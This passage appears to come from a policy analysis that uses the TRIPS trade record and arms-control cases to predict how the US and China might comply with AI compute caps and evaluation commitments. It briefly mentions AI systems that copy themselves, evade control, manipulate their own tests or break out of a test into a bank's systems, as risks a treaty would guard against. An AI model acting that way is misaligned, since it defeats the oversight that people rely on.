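But nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Suppose the advantage is worth w in the first year after discovery and halves every year, while the penalty continues. At d = 0.9, the total value on the day of discovery is about 1.8w for the advantage and 10s for the penalty, so the cheater gains more than it loses after discovery only if w is more than 5.5 times s. The model therefore still holds if rivals can catch up within a few years, but not if AI speeds up research so much that the leader's advantage keeps growing.

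The balance of power is also different. Brazil could do little to hurt the United States in 1988, whereas China can now withhold rare earths. This weakens the comparison only partly, because enforcement would also be difficult between equals. The United States ignored the ruling on music in bars partly because the EU was permitted so little retaliation. A treaty between equals would not have that problem, but each government would hesitate to punish the other for fear of retaliation.

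### Where the comparison holds

TRIPS requires governments to control film pirates and drug companies, and an AI treaty would require them to control private laboratories, cloud companies and chip sellers. Chayes and Chayes argued that it is harder for a government to control private actors than its own conduct. Even a sincere promise by national leaders can fail at lower levels of government, as it did when Chinese local officials warned factories before a raid.

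Like TRIPS, an AI treaty would also deal with knowledge that is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A stolen set of model weights, like a pirated film, works as well as the original, and the owner can't take it back. The United States and China already argue about AI in these terms. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China has accused the United States of wanting a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. The two countries' negotiators had much the same argument about software in the 1990s.

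Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so a compute limit is more like arms control than like TRIPS. A duty to share or protect models would be closer to TRIPS.

The two countries also held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators could therefore give AI safety lower priority than soybeans and rare earths, as they seem to have done with IP.

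The TRIPS record is probably a good guide to what happens inside a country after it signs a treaty, but not to how large a temptation its leaders will resist. Two cases in which TRIPS members treated one another as enemies give some idea of how leaders respond to such temptation.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the security exception

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other states cut all relations with Qatar. The Qatari company beIN held exclusive rights to broadcast many sports leagues in the region. Within months a pirate service called beoutQ was selling beIN's channels to Saudi viewers. beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue, and Saudi authorities brought no criminal case, according to a summary by WITA, a Washington trade association. Saudi Arabia denied any link to the pirates.

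Qatar filed a WTO complaint against Saudi Arabia in October 2018. Saudi Arabia relied on Article 73 of TRIPS, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security during a war or other emergency in international relations. USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) argued that this exception is "self-judging", so a panel may not second-guess a government that invokes it.

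In *Saudi Arabia* (2020), the WTO panel checked whether an emergency existed and whether each Saudi measure had a plausible connection to it. There clearly was an emergency. Preventing the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris, so the panel accepted the security defense for that measure. It rejected the defense for the failure to prosecute beoutQ, which pirated beIN's broadcasts. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also hurt right holders from other countries.

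Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, in *Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, called this the first time in 73 years that a panel had rejected the security defense. The length of that period adds little to the ruling's significance, because governments had mostly avoided testing the defense. Slaw's *WTO National Security Exception* (2020) explained that only one earlier panel report on it had taken effect.

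Saudi Arabia appealed the WTO panel's ruling six weeks later, which stalled the case, and never faced a penalty. The ruling had little to do with the end of the piracy, since beoutQ's satellite channels had gone off the air in August 2019, ten months before the panel reported. USTR had put Saudi Arabia on its Priority Watch List that April, partly because of beoutQ, and football leagues were campaigning against the piracy too. The Premier League may have had more influence over Saudi Arabia than the WTO did. Saudi Arabia moved to lift its ban on beIN in October 2021, nine months after the Gulf states restored relations. A day later, a group led by the Saudi state investment fund bought the English football club Newcastle United. The group's bid had stalled in 2020 amid complaints about the piracy, though the Premier League said the main obstacle was who would control the club.

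The American argument in this case matters more for an AI treaty than the ruling does. Nearly every duty to limit or reveal AI work affects national security, so a self-judging exception would let either government excuse almost any breach. Arms treaties usually let members withdraw instead. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events endanger it. That notice at least warns the other members, whereas a government can invoke an exception after it has been caught breaking the treaty.

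### Russia stops paying for patents

On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia issued Decree 299, which eliminated compensation for patents used without consent if their owners were connected to states that Russia calls unfriendly. Russia's civil code already allowed such use in cases of "extreme need" related to defense, security or people's life and health. Owners had previously been due 0.5 percent of the user's income from the patented product, according to FIPS, a Russian patent agency. Baker McKenzie's *Russia adopts zero compensation to patent owners from unfriendly countries* counted 48 unfriendly states. An owner was considered connected to one of them if it was a citizen, was incorporated there, or mainly did business or made its profits there.

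The decree cost a patent owner only $50,000 on sales of $10 million. Sojuzpatent's *Government-Authorized Use of Patents in Russia* (2022) criticized commentators for treating a change in an old procedure as the end of patent protection. Morgan Lewis' *Russian decree undermines value of certain patents* (2022) pointed out that the government also has to issue a separate order naming each patent before the decree applies. But DLA Piper's *Russian Government Assumes Broad Powers to Curtail IP Rights* (2022) noted that the law does not define "extreme need", so the government could extend the practice whenever it liked. In late 2023 the government authorized Russian copies of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, after the Danish manufacturer had stopped supplying it.

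Paying patent owners nothing because of their nationality seems to breach the TRIPS rules on compensation and on equal treatment of foreigners, unless Article 73 excuses it. Russia could certainly cite an emergency. Its lawyers knew the test well, because Russia had won the earlier case on the security exception, over Ukrainian goods in transit.

Russia faced almost no extra penalty for the decree. The American patent office cut its ties with the Russian one, but Western governments that might have punished Russia for copying patents had already used most of their trade penalties in response to the war. In the model, s was therefore close to zero. Rivals would likewise have few trade penalties left to enforce an AI treaty if they had already cut off chips, minerals and most other trade over Taiwan.

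Russia still kept its patent system because it had to consider its own inventors and patent owners from friendlier countries. It withdrew only one benefit from one group of foreigners. This selective implementation, even during a war, suggests that a rival could stay in an AI treaty for years while honoring only the parts it found useful.

### What arms control adds

Scholars of arms control assume that the parties might fight. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that enemies seldom agree to limit weapons that are expensive for both because the inspections needed to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps the other side win a war. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to reveal a breach and still safe for the state that allows it, and often no such level exists.

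Their main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein gave up most of his banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because he feared that their findings would help the United States bomb or overthrow him. He had some reason to fear this, since American intelligence did use the inspections to listen in on Iraqi communications.

Monitoring compliance with TRIPS poses little security risk to the country being monitored. An investigator who counts pirated discs in a Shanghai market learns nothing that threatens China. At an AI data center, the risk would depend on what the inspector checks. Counting chips reveals roughly how much computing power a rival has, which satellites and sales records may already suggest, but an inspector who reads the training code to see whether a model is dangerous may learn how to build it.

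Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements and at least one alleged or proven breach of each.

| Agreement | How members check | Breach or dispute | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections by an international agency | Iran's secret nuclear program | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002; sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015 |
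| START treaties between the United States and Russia | Inspections, satellites, exchanges of data | Russia refused inspections | The United States reported a breach in January 2023; Russia suspended its participation a month later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections by an international body | Syria used chemical weapons | Syria lost some of its rights as a member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and related technology | Shared information | Critics accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists | Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a change |
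| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | Secret Soviet weapons program | Defectors exposed it |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the Soviet case supports them. The biological weapons treaty took effect in 1975, and the first senior defector from the Soviet program reached Britain in 1989. With a lag of 14 years and d at 0.9, deterring the Soviet Union would have required a yearly penalty more than three times the yearly gain. The United States later rejected a proposal for checking compliance, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. So the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe applies to trade secrets as well as military secrets, and an American AI laboratory has both kinds.

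People with inside knowledge exposed both the Soviet and the Iranian programs. TRIPS has depended on film studios and drug companies to do most of the looking for breaches. An AI treaty would have no similar companies to rely on, so protecting employees who report a hidden training run could matter as much as inspections.

Russia's suspension of the New START nuclear treaty resembles the Saudi case, because a political quarrel ended cooperation on an unrelated matter. Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine, not a complaint about missiles. Russia and the United States both said they would stay within the warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections are the easiest part of a treaty to stop when every visit needs new consent.

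The Iranian deal broke down because of the United States, which left it in 2018 and restored its sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran kept to the deal for a while and then gradually stopped observing its limits. Any country that accepts limits on AI in return for chips or trade would know that it could lose those benefits even if it complied.

The researchers chose these five examples, so they don't show how often such agreements fail. Some proposals for AI start from the pessimistic lesson. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training, and makes verification central because the members would not trust one another.

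*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), written by twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe, examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, "We test our models responsibly" is too vague to check, but "This data center ran no training job above 10^24 FLOP in March" could be checked, at least in principle. The paper sets out three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It is encouraging that Chinese and American researchers could agree on these approaches, but neither government has accepted any of them.

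### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a lack of trust need not prevent an agreement. She thinks the two governments can disagree about privacy, censorship and military use as long as they agree on which catastrophes neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves and evade control, or that help someone make a biological weapon.

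They would then negotiate warning signs in advance. Candidates include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, and unusual jumps in compute use. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards could keep up with, specified development work would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to "make cheating sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is in each side's interest.

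This applies the enforcement view to AI, and it has the advantage of defining danger before anyone knows who will reach it first. Some warning signs are much easier to see than others, though. A large new data center needs visible land and power lines, while the share of a laboratory's research done by its AI is an internal figure that the company or its government could misreport. The leading country would also usually reach a warning sign first, so the country told to slow down would usually be the one with the most to lose by doing so. It could spend months disputing whether the threshold had been met, much as WTO members still dispute what "effective action" means.

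Other observers expect much less. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could help just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests "AI safety in parallel", where each side improves its own safeguards and shares limited information about new threats and how to test for dangerous abilities. Compliance would be easy because neither government would have to give up anything it wanted. That would also make it a shallow agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues, though a useful testing method would still be worth having.

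Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that suspicions about intent, access and verification could undermine even the talks. It also notes that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American statement came four months later. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

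Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

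The channel should work best for incidents that the other side would discover anyway. If an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese bank's computers, the bank might notice, so Washington would gain little by staying silent and might prevent a crisis by calling first. If the same model had only tried to copy itself inside an American laboratory, China would probably never find out, and Washington would have less reason to report it.

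The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

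That promise is easy to make, because few commanders want to give up control of a war. It is also almost impossible to check. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in two seconds is involved in the decision, and an outsider could not tell whether the officer read the list.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy with a licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the threat to withhold chips will weaken as Chinese factories improve. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami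 in December, shortly before the tariff truce runs out.

Neither country has yet accepted an AI obligation that would make it cancel something it planned to do, so these agreements can't show how either would treat a compute limit.

### Four questions for any commitment

The cases suggest asking whether other states can see a breach of a proposed AI duty, who at home gains from compliance, what other states can withhold in response to a breach, and how fast they can act.

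In the model, visibility and speed together determine the lag L, what others can withhold sets the penalty s, and strong supporters at home reduce the net gain g that a government expects from cheating. Here is how some of the commitments compare.

| Commitment | Could others see a breach? | Who at home gained from compliance? | What could others withhold? | How fast could they act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
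| China, pirated disc plants, 1996 | Yes, the plants were few and large | Exporters facing tariffs | Access to the American market | About a month | Exports of pirated discs fell sharply |
| United States, music in bars, from 2000 | Yes, in a public statute | Songwriters, but bars and shops opposed them | About €1.2 million a year | Years | No change in the law |
| Russia, payment for patents, 2022 | Yes, in a public decree | Few people with influence | Little that sanctions had not already taken | At once | Payments cut to zero |
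| Soviet Union, biological weapons, from 1975 | No, until defectors spoke | Nobody with power | A good deal | After 14 years or more | A large secret program |
| United States and China, humans in military decisions, 2026 | Hardly | Commanders who want to keep control | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Too early to tell |

The only clear success in the table does well in every column. Russia's breach was public and other states could respond at once, but they had little left to withhold. Other states could have threatened the Soviet Union with a great deal if they had known what it was doing. Strength in one column doesn't seem to make up for weakness in another. The one exception is that a government may keep a promise nobody can check if powerful people at home want it kept.

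Because the questions come from the same cases, their fit with those cases does not test them. A fair test would be to answer them for a new commitment when governments sign it, then compare the answers with the governments' conduct several years later. The questions also leave out administrative capacity, which matters less for the United States and China than it would for a treaty with many poorer members.

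An AI treaty would also need a faster response than TRIPS did. A penalty that comes after two years can still protect most of a twenty-year patent. But if a banned training run takes a week and its advantage lasts, other states have to notice the preparations, such as chip deliveries or a new power supply, early enough to stop the run.

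## What the record predicts for limits on AI compute

A cap on training compute should be easier to check than most promises about AI. Developers need thousands of specialized chips to train a large model, and the chips need buildings and electricity. But a lot depends on where governments set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposals that would ban training above a stated limit, and the limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. (Barten also co-wrote the Scholefield treaty.)

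### What outsiders can see

New chips are the easiest thing to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data center, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors as well.

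Sales records cover most existing AI chips. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Smaller companies probably own most of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch's survey of data centers, which looked only for large ones, had located 15 percent of the chips.

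Nobody could hide the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100s to 300,000 by June 2025, and on that trend it would have passed a million in the autumn of 2026.

Small sites are much harder to find. Data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, and a small one needs nothing unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The last two columns use the chip speed given in the If Anyone Builds It draft and assume that the chips run at full speed throughout. Real training runs might take two or three times as long.

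| Size in H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers and a steady 10-megawatt load | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A huge complex with its own power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |

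Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^27 would be looking for something big, and a site with 100,000 chips would take months to exceed the cap, which would give them time to find it. But someone with a single container of chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 in four months. The strictest caps are therefore the hardest to enforce, which is a problem for the people who propose them because they think even fairly small training runs are dangerous.

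Power records help only a little, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw more than 10 megawatts, as do between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state has deliberately hidden. Their estimate rests on public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

Inside a declared site, inspectors could count chips, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a job to see whether the results match. They could also question staff, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. If doubt remained, they could insist that the operator switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient, but they don't address how the United States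 and China would check each other's inspections, which may be the hardest part.

Nuclear inspections have the same weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, though a failure that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. An earlier system concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments tightened the rules only after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

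### What is harder to see

A developer could also split a run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Each group would draw about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. Twenty groups would have 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in four months at full speed, though sending data between sites would slow them down. Developers have little reason to split runs this way today, but they would have more reason to if compute were capped.

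Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap, even if every data center complied. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^25, and a site with 10,000 H100s could train it in five weeks.

Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to stop this. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the head of its international agency change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it. The council would then have to vote on the cap again every year or two, and the laboratories with the most to lose would know which vote to lobby against.

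### Chip export controls as a test

The United States has been trying to limit China's compute since October 2022. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell China chips above a certain performance. Regulators measure a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 chip has a TPP of 15,840.

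| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences needed for advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More controls, including on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences needed for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| November 2025 | Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies suspended for a year | Looser |
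| January 2026 | Licences for the much stronger H200 considered case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences needed for large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses, but it set conditions. Shipments to China can be at most half of what American customers receive, an American laboratory has to test samples before export, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Checks like these can be poorly enforced. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

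The United States loosened some export controls as part of a trade. When China cut off rare earths in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restore the supply, according to SemiAnalysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule on affiliates two weeks after the Busan truce. Washington had justified the chip controls on national security grounds, but it negotiated over them alongside soybeans.

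Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Epoch made one estimate, about 530,000, from indictments and news reports about chips that left legal channels, and another, about 700,000, from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells. The two estimates share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

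The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about a quarter of the total, partly because authorities catch a similar share of tax evasion. It allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Customs data give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*.

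The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how long detection can take. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that a new Singaporean company took it over in November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred chip sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Megaspeed had almost no money and no customers, but Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days after the takeover, and it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other suppliers kept delivering.

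Investigators are still trying to find out how many of those chips went to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he hadn't known Megaspeed was diverting any. McGuire, who favors strict controls, blames the government for leaving enforcement to companies. That seems fair, because Nvidia was checking customers it wanted to keep.

China never agreed to these controls, so they are an imperfect test of a treaty. Selling a smuggled H100 is legal in China, and dealers advertise openly. A 2025 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings for banned chips, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. If Beijing had promised to limit compute and meant it, Chinese police could close these dealers, and there would probably be much less smuggling. If Beijing did not intend to comply, it could hide chips far better than private dealers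 do.

The controls seem to have kept China behind. Epoch estimates that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, and that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one. American companies would have bought more than Chinese ones anyway, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. But preserving a lead is much easier than enforcing a cap, since one percent of the smuggled chips, about 6,600, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days.

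### Did the controls push China to make its own chips?

American threats to restrict trade over TRIPS worked because exporters, such as Brazilian shoe companies, couldn't replace the American customers they stood to lose. But a country that loses access to American chips can try to make its own, and further threats to withhold chips become weaker as it makes progress.

In the detection-lag model with d at 0.9, a permanent penalty of s a year is worth 10s on the day it starts. If the target finds substitutes that shrink the loss by a fifth each year, the same penalty is worth about 3.6s and would deter roughly a third as much.

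China is trying to replace foreign AI chips with its own. According to Mills, Chinese chip makers had 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Chinese regulators also banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the think tank IFP. The ban suggests that the government isn't very afraid of losing access to foreign chips, or that it wants its opponent to think so.

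But a company's market share can rise just because its competitor has left, and China's total output is still far from enough for self-sufficiency. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

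It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, three years before the broad chip controls, and China wanted its own chip industry well before that. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought it more customers. They also gave Huawei a protected home market, so a powerful Chinese company now benefits from an American restriction and could lose out if a treaty lifted it.

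Withholding chips will remain a serious penalty against China for the next few years, but it may not be one by the 2030s. If a treaty relied on this penalty, its enforcement would be strongest at the beginning, when governments are most likely to comply anyway.

### Denying chips to states outside a treaty

The If Anyone Builds It draft would make access to chips a reason to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that wanted a modern data center would have to sign, declare its large clusters within 120 days and let inspectors in.

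Restricting chip sales to non-members should work quite well on states that can't make advanced chips, which is nearly all of them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and almost every country eventually joined, though aid for poorer members also helped. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, so a coalition would need only a handful of governments, though it couldn't do without any of them. If the Netherlands or South Korea stayed out, members would have to pressure a friendly country whose companies would lose sales.

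Efforts to deny outsiders AI compute must also cover rented computing. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips, but only one restricts outsiders' cloud access. The United States left the same gap for four years. Its November rule covers large-scale renting and requires licences for many sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the Commerce Secretary considered a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

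States that sign an AI treaty to get chips may behave like states that signed TRIPS to sell textiles. A government could register its data centers and receive its chips, but assign only two people to inspect the data centers. Members could guard against this by releasing chips in installments, each conditional on a successful inspection. Because chips need replacing every few years, members would keep some influence over a country after it joined. The United States mostly lost that influence once its trade agreements were in force.

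China's position is different because it makes its own chips. It could stay outside a treaty with slower and fewer chips but no cap, and it could supply other countries that refused to join. Denying China foreign chips can put it at a disadvantage if it refuses a treaty, but probably can't stop it from refusing. Offering to lift existing export controls may be a better inducement.

### A laboratory just under the cap

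Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the limit in one of the four proposals. A leading laboratory reports a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors confirm that it used 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the limit. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The laboratory says its chips were busy 35 percent of the time, and the run was legal if the true figure was below 39 percent.

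The national agency now has to decide whether to believe the laboratory. Electricity bills are too imprecise to resolve a difference of four percentage points. Detailed logs might be precise enough, but they also reveal how the laboratory trains its models, and its lawyers object to handing them over. The laboratory also wants to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve the model, which it calls a separate run. If that compute were added to the first run's, the total would exceed the cap even by the laboratory's own figures.

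Suppose the agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the first run was illegal. Stopping the laboratory would cost the country $100 million. Ignoring a breach would cost it $1 billion if the other side found out, but the chance of that is only 20 percent. The expected cost of doing nothing is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $60 million, so the agency does nothing. If foreign inspectors could read the logs and had a 90 percent chance of finding a breach, the expected cost would be $270 million, and the agency would act.

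These numbers are invented, but the Chinese officials who protected local factories had the same kind of incentive. Even without being corrupt, the agency could favor a domestic company by giving it the benefit of the doubt each time. This would be as hard for a foreign government to prove as weak enforcement against a seller with 499 pirated discs was for the Americans.

The American rule of November 2026 already has a fixed threshold. It applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 757 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips between two linked buildings. But a customer could still rent 750 chips from each of several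 unconnected companies. The exporter also needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use. At full speed, 750 H100s would break the If Anyone Builds It cap in about 16 days. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to slow China down, but a treaty could not use the same threshold.

### The prediction

The TRIPS record suggests that the United States and China would comply with the visible part of a compute cap and comply only loosely with the rest. With a cap near 10^27 FLOP and inspectors on site, there is perhaps a 70 percent chance that both would keep their largest declared data centers within it for the first three years. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, someone in one of the two countries would more likely than not exceed it during that time, and outsiders might never know. These odds are judgments from a few cases, most of them about money, and could easily be off by 20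 percentage points.

There is better evidence for what would happen near the threshold. Laboratories would report many training runs just under the limit, describe long projects as several short ones, and rent computing power in places with few inspectors. National agencies would settle most doubtful cases in favor of their own companies. This happens with many fixed thresholds, and TRIPS members did similar things when their duties were vague or left to local officials.

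Few organized domestic groups would want the cap, apart from laboratories that hoped it would hold back the leader. It would also get harder to comply with over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a cap set at ten times the largest current run would start to limit training in about 20 months, and we would learn little from compliance before then.

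The two countries could test the technical side of verification before signing anything. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. A similar test for compute could take place in a third country. One team would set up 30 clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips each among ordinary buildings, and a joint group of inspectors would have six months to find them. At declared sites, operators would run jobs slightly above and below a limit, and inspectors would have to identify which jobs exceeded it.

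The organizers should publish false alarms as well as misses, because a method that flags every hospital with a large chiller is useless. If the inspectors found all 30 clusters, they could be 95 percent confident that their detection rate for similar sites was at least 90 percent. If the test had only 10 clusters and they found them all, they could be equally confident only that the rate was at least 74 percent.

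A trial like this can't show whether a government would stop its own best laboratory. To test that, the two countries could start with a modest cap and real inspections, as the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and watch how each national agency handled its first doubtful case. If either agency halted a run that its government badly wanted, on evidence the agency could have ignored, the prediction here would be too pessimistic.

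## What the record predicts for AI evaluation commitments

To carry out an evaluation commitment, a state has to pass a law and set up a testing institute, then test each model thoroughly, then stop any model that fails. The answers to the four questions differ for each step.

| Duty | Could others see a breach? | Who at home gains from compliance? | What could others withhold? | How fast could they act? |
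|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law and set up a testing institute | Yes, both are public | Officials, auditors, testing companies | Recognition of the country's certificates | Within weeks |
| Test each model thoroughly | Hardly, unless they can repeat the test | Security agencies that want to know what models can do | Recognition, if they can show that the tests are weak | Months, because they need evidence first |
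| Stop a model that fails | Sometimes, but an ordered delay looks like any other delay | Rival laboratories and some of the public | Chips or trade | Probably too late if the laboratory is already using the model |

Governments have reasons to test AI models whether or not a treaty requires it. A defense ministry, for example, wants to know whether a new model can hack into power stations. It has much less reason to share the result with a rival country, or to restrict its own country's best AI laboratory because of it.

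The TRIPS duty closest to an AI evaluation commitment is the duty to enforce intellectual property law at home. Foreign governments could read a member's piracy statute and count its courts, but they struggled to prove that its police did too little. The United States lost its main claim against China in DS362 for lack of such proof. Compliance with an evaluation duty could be even harder to judge, because pirated discs were at least on sale in the street, while a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for leaves no evidence until someone uses it.

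### What companies did about earlier promises

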